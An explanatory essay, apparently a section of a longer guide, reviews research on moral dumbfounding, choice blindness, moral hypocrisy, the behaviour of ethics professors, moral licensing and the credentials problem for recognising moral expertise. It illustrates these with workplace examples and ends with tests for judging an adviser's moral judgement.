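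Some of the reasons they gave up were also better than the interviewer's reply. Someone who condemns drunk driving because it could kill people need not change her mind when one drunk driver gets home safely. Similarly, a student who thinks Julie and Mark recklessly put their relationship at risk can still think so even if nothing went wrong.

In a third study, Royzman and colleagues looked among 53 students for people who had no such reasons. Fourteen believed both that the siblings had done no harm and that breaking a moral norm is wrong only if it harms someone. Four of them had still condemned the siblings. After interviews, one dropped her verdict, another dropped the principle, and a third explained that he had only been reporting what society thinks. The fourth was the only one of the 53 students who remained dumbfounded.

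McHugh, McGann and colleagues, in *Reasons or Rationalisations*, replied that agreeing with a reason doesn't show that it produced the verdict. In their example, a man turns down a swim because it is too much effort. His friend adds that a surfing competition will have made the beach crowded, and the man says, "Yeah exactly!" The crowds support his decision, but he had already made it because of the effort.

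Their three studies, of 110, 111 and 502 people, support this point. More than half of those who saw nothing wrong in what the siblings did also endorsed at least one of Royzman's reasons for condemning it. In each study, about 18 per cent of participants said that it was wrong but they couldn't think of a reason. McHugh and colleagues then excluded only people who had both stated a reason in their own words and endorsed it when asked separately. That left 52 dumbfounded people in the largest study, about 10 per cent of the sample. The figure rose to 14 per cent when people who objected to harm were excluded only if they also objected to boxing and contact sports. That test is too demanding, since someone can accept the risk of injury in a rugby match and still object to what the siblings risked.

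McHugh and colleagues (2017), in *Searching for moral dumbfounding*, repeated the original interviews and found that 17 per cent of participants admitted having no reason. McHugh, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Just wrong?*, tried a computer version of the task outside the West. The table shows the percentage of each sample who said that an act was wrong but that they couldn't think of a reason.

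| Sample | Incest between siblings | Eating flesh from a corpse | Pushing one man to his death to save five people | Heinz's theft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 42 students in China | 17 | 31 | 21 | 19 |
| 181 Indians | 18 | 24 | 26 | 11 |
| 253 people, mainly from the Middle East and North Africa | Not asked | Not asked | 19 | 12 |

About half of the Chinese and Indian participants gave this answer for at least one of the four cases. The last two columns cover dilemmas that psychologists expected people to reason through, so people can lack a ready reason even when no taboo is involved.

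Most people give reasons, and dumbfounding is much less common than the original study suggested. This is compatible with Haidt's model, in which people who look for a supporting reason usually find one. Royzman's results don't show whether the reason or the judgement came first either, since a student might expect the siblings to suffer only because she has already condemned them. Royzman and colleagues accept that this may have happened, but say that such a student would still have a reason. *Moral Dumbfounding*, a lecture page, describes an experiment by Haidt and Björklund that offers a better clue. Keeping people's minds busy made them more dumbfounded without changing their verdicts. If that result holds up, finding reasons takes mental effort that reaching the verdict does not.

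### Defending the opposite answer

Another way to test whether people can supply reasons after the fact is to secretly reverse their answers and ask them to explain. Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012), in *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, did this with 160 people walking through a park. Participants rated their agreement with 12 moral statements from 1 to 9. About half read general principles, and the rest read statements on current issues, such as whether the state should be allowed to monitor e-mail on a large scale to fight crime and terrorism.

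The survey was on a clipboard, and a lightly glued slip of paper covered some of the statements on the first page. When participants folded that page over the back, the slip stuck to the clipboard and exposed the opposite statements underneath. Their ratings did not change, so someone who had strongly agreed that the state should not monitor e-mail now seemed to have strongly agreed that it should. The experimenters asked participants to read out and explain three of their answers, including two that the slip had reversed.

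Participants failed to correct just over half of the reversals, and 69 per cent missed at least one of the two. The uncorrected reversals moved their answers by an average of 4.4 points, so most of these participants had not been indifferent. People were more likely to correct an answer if they had felt strongly about the statement, but they still left nearly a third of answers at the ends of the scale uncorrected. Those who said they had strong moral convictions in general did no better than anyone else. Participants often gave clear and coherent arguments for the opposite of what they had just marked.

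Those arguments can't have produced the original answers. They may still have been sincere, because someone who sees her own mark next to a statement might come to agree with it. Some participants may also have noticed the change without being able to report it. *Restoring sight in choice blindness* (2025) describes evidence of this from people's pupils and behaviour. In any case, a listener in the park would have heard relevant, sincere reasons that had played no part in the original answer. The reasoning traces of language models raise the same concern.

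The survey raises a more serious doubt than the dumbfounding studies do. Someone who can't explain why incest is wrong may still have a stable view of it. But moving the slip of paper changed nothing about surveillance, so a person whose opinion changed as a result was not tracking what is right about surveillance.

### Principles people follow but cannot state

People who can't explain a moral judgement may still be responding to something relevant. Uhlmann and Zhu found that when someone did something harmless but offensive, people were less often dumbfounded about their judgement of the person than about their judgement of the act. The researchers attribute this partly to how much such acts can reveal about a person. So someone who calls the act wrong but can't say why may be reacting to what it suggests about the character of the person who did it.

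Marc Hauser, Fiery Cushman and colleagues studied the unstated principles behind moral judgements in *A Dissociation Between Moral Judgments and Justifications* (2007), using several thousand online volunteers. In one case, a passenger can turn a runaway train onto a side track, where it will kill one person instead of five. In another, a man can save the five only by pushing somebody off a footbridge into the train's path. About 85 per cent of the volunteers thought turning the train was permissible, but about 12 per cent thought the push was.

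Those cases differ in many ways, so the researchers also used a more closely matched pair. In both, a bystander can send the train onto a loop that rejoins the main track before the five people. In the first version, the train will stop only because it hits a heavy man on the loop. In the second, a heavy object will stop the train, but a man is standing in front of the object. Fifty-six per cent thought diverting the train was permissible in the first version, and 72 per cent thought so in the second.

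This pattern fits the doctrine of double effect, which holds that it is worse to use someone's death as a means than to cause it as a foreseen side effect. Yet most volunteers could not give a justification that accounted for their verdicts. In a related study the year before, Cushman, Liane Young and Hauser found that about four in five people could explain verdicts that treated harmful acts as worse than harmful omissions, but only about a third could explain verdicts that depended on the difference between a means and a side effect.

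So a verdict can depend quite regularly on a feature the person can't name. Whether the verdict tracks what is right depends on whether that feature matters morally. Many philosophers think the difference between a means and a side effect matters. Utilitarians, who judge acts by their consequences, would say the volunteers shared a bias. The volunteers' poor explanations don't help settle this disagreement.

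The same is true of Helen's advice about Mr Ellis. It tracked what was right because it changed with his wishes and not with the doctor's politics. Her advice in each of the four situations would have been the same even if she had made up a reason about hospital policy when a colleague asked her to explain it. The made-up reason would make her a worse teacher, because the junior doctor might apply it to the wrong patient, but it would not show that her own judgement was worse.

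In *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?* (2012), Eric Schwitzgebel and Cushman gave pairs of similar cases in different orders to 324 professional philosophers and to larger groups of other academics and people outside universities. The order affected the philosophers' verdicts about as much as everyone else's, even though philosophers know the doctrine of double effect by name and might be expected to apply it more consistently. One effect of order was that people who read about pushing someone before they read about turning the train were more likely to judge the two alike.

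The order of the cases also affected which general principles the philosophers endorsed afterwards. Some of them seem to have fitted their principles to verdicts they would not have reached if the cases had come in another order. In a 2015 follow-up study, Schwitzgebel and Cushman made some participants wait and encouraged them to think about other versions of the case. This didn't reduce the effect, and philosophers who claimed expertise on the issue were just as susceptible.

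The order in which someone reads two stories has no bearing on whether it is right to push a man off a bridge, so to the extent that the order influenced the philosophers' verdicts, those verdicts failed to track what is right. But these are difficult cases on which philosophers disagree, and a different order would probably not have changed many minds about the warehouse manager.

### When arguments change judgements

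Joseph Paxton, Leo Ungar and Joshua Greene returned to Julie and Mark in *Reflection and Reasoning in Moral Judgment* (2012). Their participants read either a strong or a weak argument in the siblings' defence. The strong argument was that people evolved to find incest disgusting because it tends to produce unhealthy children, and the siblings' contraception removed that danger. The weak one was that the siblings had added to the amount of love in the world. Some participants could answer immediately, while others first had to wait two minutes. The strong argument made people more accepting than the weak one did, but only if they had to wait.

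People needed time as well as a good argument, which is hard to explain if the strong argument worked by triggering a new intuition, as Haidt could say. This was a single experiment on one story, but it suggests that people can assess a moral argument on its merits, even when the subject disgusts them.

Reasoning can also affect verdicts long before people reach them. *Just wrong?* describes how someone who deliberately applies a rule many times may come to apply it automatically. A nurse who learned as a student to ask patients before touching them may later feel immediately that touching a patient without asking is wrong. If she accepted the rule because she understood the reasons for it, those reasons helped to produce her verdict, even though she no longer thinks about them.

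Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber, in *Why Do Humans Reason?* (2011), agree with Haidt that people mostly look for support for what they already believe. But they think reasoning evolved for arguing with others and works well when people argue, because each person makes her own case and the others look for mistakes. They cite a logic puzzle that about one person in ten solves alone but most small groups solve.

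Emmanuel Trouche, Mercier and two of the choice-blindness researchers, Johansson and Hall, tested part of this idea in *The Selective Laziness of Reasoning* (2016). They showed people arguments about reasoning problems and told them that the arguments came from somebody else, though each participant had written one of them earlier. More than half of those who didn't recognise their own argument rejected it, and they were more likely to do so if it supported a wrong answer.

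This evidence is about problems where one person can prove the answer to another, which people can seldom do in a moral dispute. Discussion also helps less when everyone agrees, since nobody has much reason to look for mistakes. Karl was wrong about the warehouse deductions, but by defending them he gave his colleagues a reason to find out whether the site had really been about to close.

### When invented reasons are useful

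Cushman goes further in *Rationalization Is Rational* (2020), arguing that inventing reasons after acting can be useful. Much of what people do comes from habit, instinct or social norms, and these can contain information that people have never put into words. By working out what would have made her action sensible, a person may arrive at a true belief or a worthwhile goal to use in later reasoning. Her account of why she acted is still false, because she didn't reason that way at the time.

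For example, a midwife might ask a patient's husband to wait outside without knowing why. When a colleague later asks why she did it, she says the woman kept glancing at him before answering. The midwife did not reason from those glances at the time. But if years of appointments have made her sensitive to signs of fear, her explanation may identify what she was responding to, and she can teach a trainee to watch for the same thing.

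The midwife could just as easily give a respectable explanation for a prejudice. *Stranger than Fiction*, a paper on the costs and benefits of everyday confabulation, describes how an inaccurate explanation can lead to further ill-grounded beliefs. If her unease really came from the husband's accent, she might still remember the glances, give the same explanation and become more confident in her bad judgement. To find out whether she was reacting to the glances or the accent, her colleague would have to check whether, at other appointments, she also sends out husbands with familiar accents when their wives seem afraid of them.

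## Do people who state good moral views act on them?

People often judge a moral claim by what the speaker does, as the midwife's colleague would. Ruth called the deductions theft but didn't sign the letter, so her colleagues might conclude that she never really minded. They may be right, but people can also fail to act on a view they sincerely hold, or behave well in front of others without holding it. Psychologists have tried to tell these cases apart with experiments in which people can look fair without being fair.

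### Being fair and looking fair

In three small studies reported in *In a Very Different Voice*, Daniel Batson and colleagues (1997) gave 80 female students a chance to be selfish. Each student had to assign one of two tasks to herself and the other to another participant. One task was easy and earned a ticket in a raffle for 30 dollars, while the other was dull and earned nothing. She chose alone behind a closed door, and the other participant would never know that anyone had chosen.

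In the first study, 16 of 20 students took the better task. The philosopher Maureen Sie, who examines the experiments in *Moral Hypocrisy and Acting for Reasons* (2015), reports that these students rated the morality of their choice at 4.4 on average, on a scale from 1 to 9. Those who took the dull task rated theirs at 8.4.

Batson then told participants that earlier ones had thought it fairest to give both people an equal chance of the better task, and left them a coin they could flip. Half of them flipped it. Ninety per cent of the flippers ended up with the better task, the same proportion as among those who hadn't flipped. Ten people flipping a fair coin would get nine or more wins only about 1% of the time, so some losers must have ignored the result. If half the flippers lost, about four in five of them took the better task anyway. Yet flippers who got the better task rated their choice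 at 7.11, compared with 3.56 among people who took it without flipping.

The coin flip separates two motives that usually lead to the same behaviour. People who want to be fair will flip the coin and accept the result, so about half of them should get the dull task. People who want only to look fair, even to themselves, can flip it and then take the better task whichever side comes up. Batson calls wanting to be moral "moral integrity" and wanting to appear moral without the sacrifice that being moral requires "moral hypocrisy". In *Moral masquerades* (2008), he reports considerable evidence of hypocrisy and little of integrity.

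Participants chose in private, so they seemed to have little reason to put on a show, and Batson suspected that they were deceiving themselves. They may have decided what heads meant only after flipping the coin. To prevent this, Batson and colleagues (1999), in *Moral Hypocrisy*, labelled the sides of the coin with the two assignments, but the flippers still favoured themselves. According to Sie, when participants chose in front of a mirror, those who flipped the coin no longer favoured themselves, and only 62 per cent of those who didn't flip took the better task. A mirror doesn't let anyone else watch, so fear of exposure probably isn't the reason. Batson's explanation is that people normally avoid comparing their behaviour with their standards, and seeing themselves makes that comparison harder to avoid.

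But the mirror helped only when the experimenters had mentioned fairness beforehand. Otherwise, the mirror made people act less morally and change their standards to match. Four participants said the most moral choice was to take the better task oneself, and five said there was no morally right way to divide the tasks.

There is also evidence that people who only appear to be fair know they are being unfair. *Moral hypocrisy: impression management or self-deception?* reports three studies, with 256 participants, in which people let an apparently fair coin decide how much money they got only if they could fudge the result. If they had fooled themselves into thinking they were being fair, they would have had less reason to avoid a coin they couldn't control.

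Sie doubts that Batson's participants did anything wrong. Two drivers who reach a parking space together and catch each other's eye can hardly deny that they have an equal claim to it. But a driver who finds a space alone needn't toss a coin with the next one to arrive, and a participant who gets to assign the tasks may think she is in the same position. She might call an equal chance the fairest option only because the experimenters' question suggested it. This is a good objection to calling people hypocrites for taking the better task, but it is less convincing for those who flipped the coin, lost and took the better task anyway, since nobody had made them flip it.

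### Ethics professors and their students

If thinking hard about ethics makes people behave better, ethics professors should behave better than their colleagues. Schwitzgebel and Rust surveyed 198 ethicists, 208 other philosophers and 167 professors in other fields for *The Moral Behavior of Ethics Professors* (2014). They asked the professors what they thought was right and what they did, and checked some answers against independent evidence. The figures on eating mammal meat, such as beef and pork, come from their manuscript, *The Self-Reported Moral Behavior of Ethics Professors* (2011).

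| | Ethicists | Other philosophers | Professors in other fields |
|---|---|---|---|
| Said that regularly eating it is bad | 60% | 45% | 19% |
| Said they ate it at their last evening meal | 37% | 33% | 45% |
| Said they never eat it | 27% | 20% | 13% |
| Average number of meals with it per week | 4.1 | 4.6 | 5.3 |

Ethicists were about three times as likely as professors outside philosophy to condemn eating meat, but the share who had eaten it at dinner the evening before was only eight percentage points lower, a difference that could have been due to chance. Ethicists were clearly more likely to say that they never ate meat. But people can easily stretch the truth in general claims like that. Of the professors who said they ate meat at one meal a week, 21 per cent had eaten it the evening before. If their answers had been accurate, the figure would have been at most one in seven, or 14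 per cent.

The professors' opinions still told Schwitzgebel and Rust something about their diets. Across the whole survey, 27 per cent of those who called eating meat bad had eaten it at their last evening meal, compared with 47 per cent of the rest. With a 20-point difference between people who disapprove and people who don't, the 41-point difference in opinion between ethicists and professors outside philosophy should produce a difference of about eight points at dinner, which is what the survey found. So an ethicist's disapproval seems to be worth about as much as anyone else's. (The other philosophers ate less meat than this calculation predicts.)

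Professors' opinions predicted much less well whether they answered students. Schwitzgebel and Rust sent professors up to three e-mails that looked as if they came from students. Professors who thought that not replying consistently to students was bad answered 63 per cent of the e-mails, and the others answered 61 per cent. Among the professors who received all three e-mails and took the survey online, 122 claimed to answer every student, but only 31 per cent of those 122 answered all three. Some later said they had taken "student" to mean a student whose name they recognised.

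Ethicists didn't behave significantly better than both comparison groups on any of the eight issues. Their behaviour matched their stated views more closely than other professors' did on voting, but less closely on giving to charity. Perhaps philosophical reflection doesn't affect behaviour, or perhaps it improves some people and gives others excuses. The comparison also assumes that ethicists didn't start out worse than their colleagues. If people with more to improve tend to choose ethics, studying it could help them without making them better than their colleagues.

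Philipp Schönegger and Johannes Wagner repeated the study with 417 professors in German-speaking countries. Bioethics Today's *Are ethicists more or less ethical* quotes their conclusion that ethicists had stronger moral views but did not differ in behaviour or consistency. One exception was that the German-speaking ethicists were more likely to be vegetarian.

An experiment can avoid the problem that people who choose to study ethics may differ from those who don't. Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer (2020), in *Do Ethics Classes Influence Student Behavior?*, assigned 1,332 students in four large philosophy classes to study the ethics of either eating meat or giving to charity. Each group read an article, could watch a video and had a 50-minute discussion. Daily Nous covered early results in *Moral Philosophy Courses Can Change Students’ Behavior*. Among students who had studied the ethics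 of eating meat, meat fell from 52 to 45 per cent of meal-plan spending, with no sign of a rebound in the two months of data.

This is good evidence that teaching ethics can change behaviour, and it doesn't depend on students' reports about themselves. A follow-up by the same three researchers, *Students Eat Less Meat After Studying Meat Ethics*, involved 730 students, half of whom also saw footage of factory farms. But Schwitzgebel and colleagues say it is unclear which part of the original teaching made the difference. The argument may have convinced the students, or hearing their classmates' disapproval may have put them off ordering a burger. The students also only had to order a different lunch. Giving away a tenth of one's income is a much bigger sacrifice, so the result doesn't show that an hour's discussion would persuade many people to do that.

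### Imagined and real choices

Many studies of moral judgement ask what people would do in imaginary cases, such as the runaway train and the footbridge. *Of Mice, Men, and Trolleys* (Bostyn, Sevenhant and Roets, 2018) compared such answers with what people did. More than 200 participants first answered questions about sacrificing one person to save five. Some then had to choose between giving one mouse an electric shock and letting five other mice receive it, while others only imagined the choice. The first group didn't know that the shocks were fake.

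People who only imagined the mice were twice as likely to refuse to shock the single mouse as people who thought the mice were real. In the group who thought the mice were real, people's earlier answers about human victims didn't predict what they did, but they did predict some of what people thought and felt about the decision.

Colman, Gold and Pulford, in *Comparing Hypothetical and Real-Life Trolley Problems*, point out that earlier studies had compared imagined with real dilemmas, and that the real-mouse study also changed the victims from people to mice and the harm from death to a shock. Someone's view about killing a person might be a poor guide to how she would treat mice. Bostyn and Roets (2019), in *Should Trolleys Be Scared of Mice?*, answer that the same questions did predict choices about imaginary mice, with a correlation of roughly 0.21. They calculate that the real-mouse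 study had at least a 97 per cent chance of detecting a link that strong. The reply is convincing, but the group who imagined the mice was small, so the correlation of 0.21 is also uncertain.

Bostyn suggested to Medical Xpress (2018) that people may give the most socially acceptable answer to an imaginary dilemma because they don't have to live with the result. If so, their answers are partly moral signalling. But the difference between words and conduct isn't obviously hypocrisy, because utilitarians would say that the people who faced the real decision behaved better than those who imagined it.

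### Does doing good excuse doing worse?

Ruth might think she has done her part by condemning the deductions in public, and so feel free to ignore the letter. Psychologists call this moral licensing, where a person who has done something good then behaves worse than she otherwise would have. If moral statements have this effect, stating a good view could make someone less likely to act on it.

Most experiments on licensing begin with a good deed and then give participants a chance to behave well or badly. *A meta-analytic review of moral licensing* combined 91 comparisons, with 7,397 participants, and estimated the effect at 0.31 standard deviations. Assuming a normal distribution, a random person who had just done something good would behave worse than one who hadn't about 59% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no effect.

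That estimate was probably too high, because researchers are more likely to publish studies that find an effect. *Has the evidence for moral licensing been inflated by publication bias?* corrected for this in two ways. One put the effect at 0.18, and the other found none. Ferguson and colleagues (2024) combined 217 results and found licensing reliably only in studies that measured bad behaviour rather than a failure to do good.

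One explanation for the mixed results is that licensing depends on having an audience. In *Observation moderates the moral licensing effect* (2025), Rotella, Jung and colleagues analysed 115 experiments with 21,770 participants and found a stronger effect when participants were observed. In an earlier draft, Rotella and colleagues put the overall effect at 0.18 and found strong support for it only in the observed cases. They conclude that licensing has more to do with reputation than with how people see themselves. People who are observed have a reputation to earn and can relax once they have done something good, but people acting in private have no such reputation at stake.

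This explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it comes from comparing different experiments, which may have differed in other ways. It is also unclear how far the explanation applies to people like Ruth, who have only posted a message. In a set of slides titled *Moral Licensing*, Donnelly (2024) cites research in which people tended to behave worse after a good deed that required no sacrifice, but tended to go on behaving well after one that did. If that is right, a post that requires no sacrifice is the kind of good deed most likely to license worse behaviour. Donnelly adds that researchers don't understand well when each effect occurs.

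### When good views and conduct come apart

Suppose a professor says that teachers ought to answer their students, but has forty unanswered student e-mails in his inbox. He may not believe what he says. He may also mean to reply every evening and watch television instead. Philosophers call this weakness of will, acting against one's own judgement about what it would be best to do. Even judgement internalists, who hold that a sincere moral judgement always brings some motivation to act on it, accept that a stronger motive can outweigh that motivation. Or he may be spending his evenings with a sick child, or the e-mails may be in a folder he never opens. The unanswered e-mails alone don't show which explanation is right.

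Batson separated weakness from pretence by letting participants in one experiment have the experimenter flip the coin. This option is useless to someone who plans to cheat, but it suits someone who wants to be fair and doubts she will accept losing. Of those who decided to use the coin, 80 per cent asked the experimenter to flip it. Sie reports that this fell to 25 per cent when doing badly on the dull task would bring mild but uncomfortable electric shocks. Half the participants then simply took the better task.

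Batson and Thompson (2001), in *Why Don't Moral People Act Morally?*, call this "overpowered integrity", meaning that people intend to be moral but give up when they see what they would have to sacrifice. Batson and Thompson also think that anyone who drops a principle whenever it requires a personal sacrifice has no real principles. That seems fair when keeping the principle means giving up a raffle ticket, but harsh when it means taking a series of shocks, and harsher still for Nadia if signing the letter could lose her the job.

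People can also be unaware of how they behave. A professor who overlooks an e-mail won't remember failing to answer it, so he may sincerely believe that he answers them all. Asking people what they intend to do may not help. Sie describes research suggesting that people tend to answer as if the world were ideal, but predict their behaviour better when asked separately what they would do in an ideal world and what they will actually do.

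Good conduct can also be misleading, because people may behave well only for fear of exposure. When Batson's participants learned that the other person would find out how they had divided the tasks, 80 per cent used the coin, up from half. But according to Sie, the division of tasks stayed the same, so the prospect of being found out only made people look fairer.

### Which behaviour is the best evidence?

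A listener can decide how much weight to give an act by considering what the person gave up and whether anyone was watching. Suppose Graham tells his colleagues that anyone who finds lost money should hand it in. One colleague thinks there is a 0.5 probability that he means it, and later learns what he did with cash he found in a corridor. The probabilities in the table are illustrative.

| What Graham finds | Who he thinks can see him | Chance he hands it in if he means what he said | Chance he hands it in if he only wants to look good | Colleague's belief that he means it, if he hands it in | Her belief if he keeps it |
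|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| £5 | A colleague | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| £5 | Nobody | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.66 | 0.09 |
| £500 | A colleague | 0.95 | 0.85 | 0.53 | 0.25 |
| £500 | Nobody | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.86 | 0.31 |

Graham's colleague learns almost nothing from his honesty when someone is watching, even with £500 at stake, because keeping the money would ruin Graham's reputation. Handing in £500 when he thinks nobody would know is the best evidence that he means what he said. Keeping £5 in private is the strongest evidence that he is insincere, since he can hardly say that the temptation was too much for him. Keeping £500 in private is worse conduct but weaker evidence, because a sincere man might also give in.

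To use this evidence, his colleague has to find out what Graham does when he thinks nobody is checking. Schwitzgebel and Rust used voting records and fictitious students, and Batson's team secretly watched some of the coin flips through a small opening in a covered window. Most listeners can't run such checks, but they may know someone the speaker had no reason to impress, such as a former assistant or the person who cleans the office.

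## How can good moral judgement be recognised without an answer key?

Graham's colleagues can learn whether he means what he says by finding out what he does with lost money, but they can't learn from this whether he is right about what people should do. On harder questions they may want advice from someone with better judgement than their own, and to find that person they have to assess people's moral judgement without a list of right answers.

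### The credentials problem

Philosophers call this difficulty the credentials problem. It can be put as an argument:

1. A listener has good reason to rely on someone's moral advice only if she has reason to think the adviser is more likely to be right than she is.
2. To have that reason, she must check some of the adviser's moral verdicts.
3. Nothing except moral judgement reveals whether a moral verdict is right, so she must check them by her own.
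4. If her judgement is good enough to check the adviser's, she doesn't need the adviser.
5. If it isn't good enough, her check is worthless.
6. So nobody who needs a good moral adviser can identify one.

The argument allows that excellent moral judges exist. It says only that the people who could use their help can't pick them out.

The philosopher Sarah McGrath contrasts moral advisers with weather forecasters. In *Sarah McGrath*, an episode of Pierson and Gibert's bioethics podcast, she points out that anyone can check an app that predicts rain in the next half hour by going outside. But when Peter Singer, a utilitarian, and Christine Korsgaard, a Kantian, disagree on a question, someone choosing between them can find out who is right only by answering the question herself. Pierson adds that a man with a terrible sense of direction can still identify a good navigator, but a man with terrible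 moral judgement will choose advisers who share his mistakes.

McGrath (2008) wrote that there is no "independent check, one not itself subject to significant controversy" on who gets moral questions right. Sherman (2014), in *Moral Disagreement and Epistemic Advantages*, reads her as implying that on hotly contested questions people should suspect themselves of error as much as they suspect their opponents.

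*Skepticism about Moral Expertise as a Puzzle for Moral Realism* (2011) examines what doubts about moral expertise mean for realists. If there are objective moral truths, some people are presumably better at finding them, and it should seem normal to take their word. Yet it sounds odd when a man says he is a vegetarian only because his wife told him that eating meat is wrong. *Moral Deference and Deference to an Epistemic Peer* suggests that this sounds odd because people regard one another as roughly equal judges of morality. Deferring on a moral question would then be as odd as looking out of a window and asking the person beside you what the weather is like.

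Two of the premises are open to doubt. Premise 2 assumes that a listener can assess a judge only by checking her verdicts, but how she reaches them may also be evidence of her judgement. Premise 4 treats moral judgement as all or nothing. Harvard Medical School's *Moral Expertise in Clinical Ethics* rejects a sharp division between moral "basics" and everything else, because ethical questions vary in complexity by degree. A listener might therefore judge simple cases well enough to check an adviser on them, but still need help with complicated ones.

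### What usually identifies an expert

In *Experts*, Goldman (2001) asked how a novice could reasonably choose between two experts who disagree. He identified five sources of evidence: the experts' arguments, agreement from other experts, credentials and other experts' appraisals, the experts' interests and biases, and their track records.

Goldman thinks track records may be the best of these, because anybody may later be able to check a claim that only experts can assess today. In 2000, hardly anyone could have said whether there would be a solar eclipse over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but people there on that day will be able to see whether it happens. The claim that it is wrong to eat meat will never become checkable in this way.

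McGrath thinks there are partial substitutes for an answer key. Suppose a man has argued with his sister about moral questions for years, and has usually come to agree with her after further thought or experience. He then has some reason to think she is right in their current disagreement. But he is judging her past opinions by his present ones, and he may have come to agree because she is persuasive. The evidence would be stronger if he had changed his mind while they weren't speaking.

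People can judge longer records in the same way. Jeremy Bentham was ahead of his time about animals, and John Stuart Mill about women. Both were utilitarians, and McGrath grants that a good record on such questions would count in utilitarianism's favour, though she says we would have to compare it with the records of Kantians and others. Anyone who judges the records this way is again using today's moral opinions as the answer key. McGrath also suggests that unjust societies may suffer more unrest, which would provide some feedback that doesn't depend on moral opinion, but unrest has many other causes.

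Evidence about interests carries over to ethics better. Goldman cites a study of published research on new cancer drugs, in which 38 per cent of reports sponsored by non-profit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5 per cent of those sponsored by drug companies. McGrath accepts that opponents of the slave trade had good reason to think money was distorting its defenders' judgement. As Sherman says, no independent check shows that financial interests make moral views less accurate, but they distort other kinds of views, so it would be surprising if moral views were immune. This kind of evidence can only lower a listener's trust, because someone with nothing to gain can still be wrong, as Karl was when he defended the warehouse deductions.

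Credentials are a poor guide to good moral judgement. *An Empirical Perspective on Moral Expertise* reports a survey of 4,087 philosophers in 96 countries. Most believed in moral expertise and thought that philosophical training helps people acquire it, but they disagreed about what it consists of, and philosophers are not neutral about the value of their own training. Singer has proposed that moral experts reason logically, understand moral concepts, know the main ethical theories, are well informed about the facts and have time to think. McGrath replies that undergraduates who paid attention in an introductory course would meet these conditions, and that professors who meet all five constantly contradict one another.

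Disagreement between two people limits how reliable they can both be. Suppose two professors answer a hundred yes-or-no moral questions and disagree on forty. If each question has one right answer, they have made at least forty mistakes between them, so their average error rate is at least 20 percent. A listener can work this out without knowing any of the answers, but she can't tell which professor made more mistakes.

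*Why Moral Expertise Needs Moral Theory* (2018) argues that moral expertise consists partly in knowing the correct or best moral theory. If so, the listener has to find out who knows the correct theory, which is at least as hard as finding out who gives good advice.

Agreement among advisers helps most when they judged independently, which is why Owen's post about the deductions was worth little. Goldman allows that someone who has already heard another adviser's view can still add evidence by agreeing with it, provided she is more likely to agree if the view is true than if it is false. For example, she might have gone through the other adviser's reasons looking for objections he had missed.

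Levy (2024), in *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, doubts that outsiders can apply this condition to science, because scientists have to rely on each other's work and only an insider can tell how much reliance is too much. Moral advisers have less justification for copying each other, since they rarely depend on other people's experimental results. But people who grew up in the same town, with the same sermons and newspapers, may share a mistake without having discussed it.

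In one respect, arguments are easier to assess in ethics. Goldman's novice usually can't tell whether a specialist's premises are true, whereas anyone in the warehouse office could follow Nadia's reasoning about the time sheets. Much moral advice also depends on ordinary facts. McGrath describes a student who accepts a history professor's view about which Nazi was the worst. The student relies on the professor's knowledge of what each of them did, which other historians can check. The credentials problem is hardest when people have the same facts and still disagree, as Karl and Nadia might.

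### How people imitate good judgement

A novice who can't assess the arguments might still notice that one speaker answers every objection while the other has no reply. Goldman calls this dialectical superiority and treats it as an inconclusive sign of expertise. Levy is more sceptical and says that well-prepared debaters will outshine genuine experts every time, unless the experts are skilled debaters too.

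People have a reason to practise looking thoughtful, because it earns respect. In *Intellectual Virtue Signaling* (2023), Levy argues that advertising one's supposed intellectual virtues for status is far more likely to do harm than advertising one's moral virtues, because it draws attention away from experts and gives contrarian opinions undue prominence. He suggests being suspicious of people who comment on one newsworthy subject after another without relevant expertise, especially if their opinions are contrarian.

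This advice is harder to use in ethics, where people don't agree on who has relevant expertise, and where the first people to condemn slavery were contrarians. Forming opinions quickly on many subjects is still a useful warning sign. Someone who settles on a view about surrogacy on Monday and another about drone strikes by Thursday has probably not examined either closely. But a patient performer can avoid these signs by pausing before he answers, saying that he has struggled with the question, and setting out considerations on both sides before announcing the conclusion he started with.

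### Rawls's competent judges

In *Outline of a Decision Procedure for Ethics* (1951), John Rawls tried to describe good moral judges without referring to their conclusions. His competent judge has at least average intelligence and ordinary knowledge of the world. She looks for reasons on both sides, is willing to reconsider, knows her own prejudices and can appreciate other people's interests. Rawls gave special weight to the judgements such people make when they have looked into the facts, feel sure, and have nothing to gain or lose from the answer.

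A listener can recognise many of these qualities in someone without first settling the question they disagree about. But she has to know which qualities improve moral judgement, and people disagree about that too. McGrath has suggested that growing up among virtuous people who rarely examine arguments might be as good a moral training as taking a series of ethics courses.

Sherman proposes a way to choose the qualities. A person can claim an advantage over her opponents in a moral dispute if most people who have considered the matter agree that it is an advantage, her opponents would probably have to admit this on reflection, and she can explain why they haven't noticed that they lack it. He thinks open-mindedness qualifies, because people who refuse to consider that they might be wrong will keep whatever mistakes they have. The moving sermons he has heard in favour of same-sex marriage don't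 qualify, because his opponents would call them indoctrination.

A judge can also correct herself by working towards reflective equilibrium, an idea that Rawls developed later. For example, she may think that only written agreements bind people, but also that it would be wrong to break a spoken promise to feed a neighbour's cat. She then has to give up one of these views or explain why this promise is an exception. Lazar, who applies the idea to assessing language models, stresses that coherence doesn't require sticking rigidly to past judgements, since a contradiction is a reason to revise them.

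This partly solves the credentials problem, because people can discover some of their mistakes without an outside check. But they can compare their views only with other views they hold, so people who start with very different views may still disagree afterwards.

### Six tests

A listener can also test for the qualities of a good judge without deciding the question in dispute. Suppose Dan has promised to sell his van to his friend Marek for £2,000. They shook hands but put nothing in writing, and Marek has sold his old car to pay for the van. Then a stranger offers £3,500. Dan asks Frances, whose judgement his neighbours admire, whether he may sell to the stranger. She says he should keep his promise. Dan isn't sure she is right, but he can test how she judges.

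1. **Same case, same answer.** A month later, Dan's cousin describes the case to Frances with different names. If she now says to take the money, and can't point to anything that has changed her mind, her first answer was worth little.
2. **No change under irrelevant changes.** She should give the same advice if Marek was born in Leeds instead of Kraków, and whether Dan talks about "accepting a better offer" or "going back on his word".
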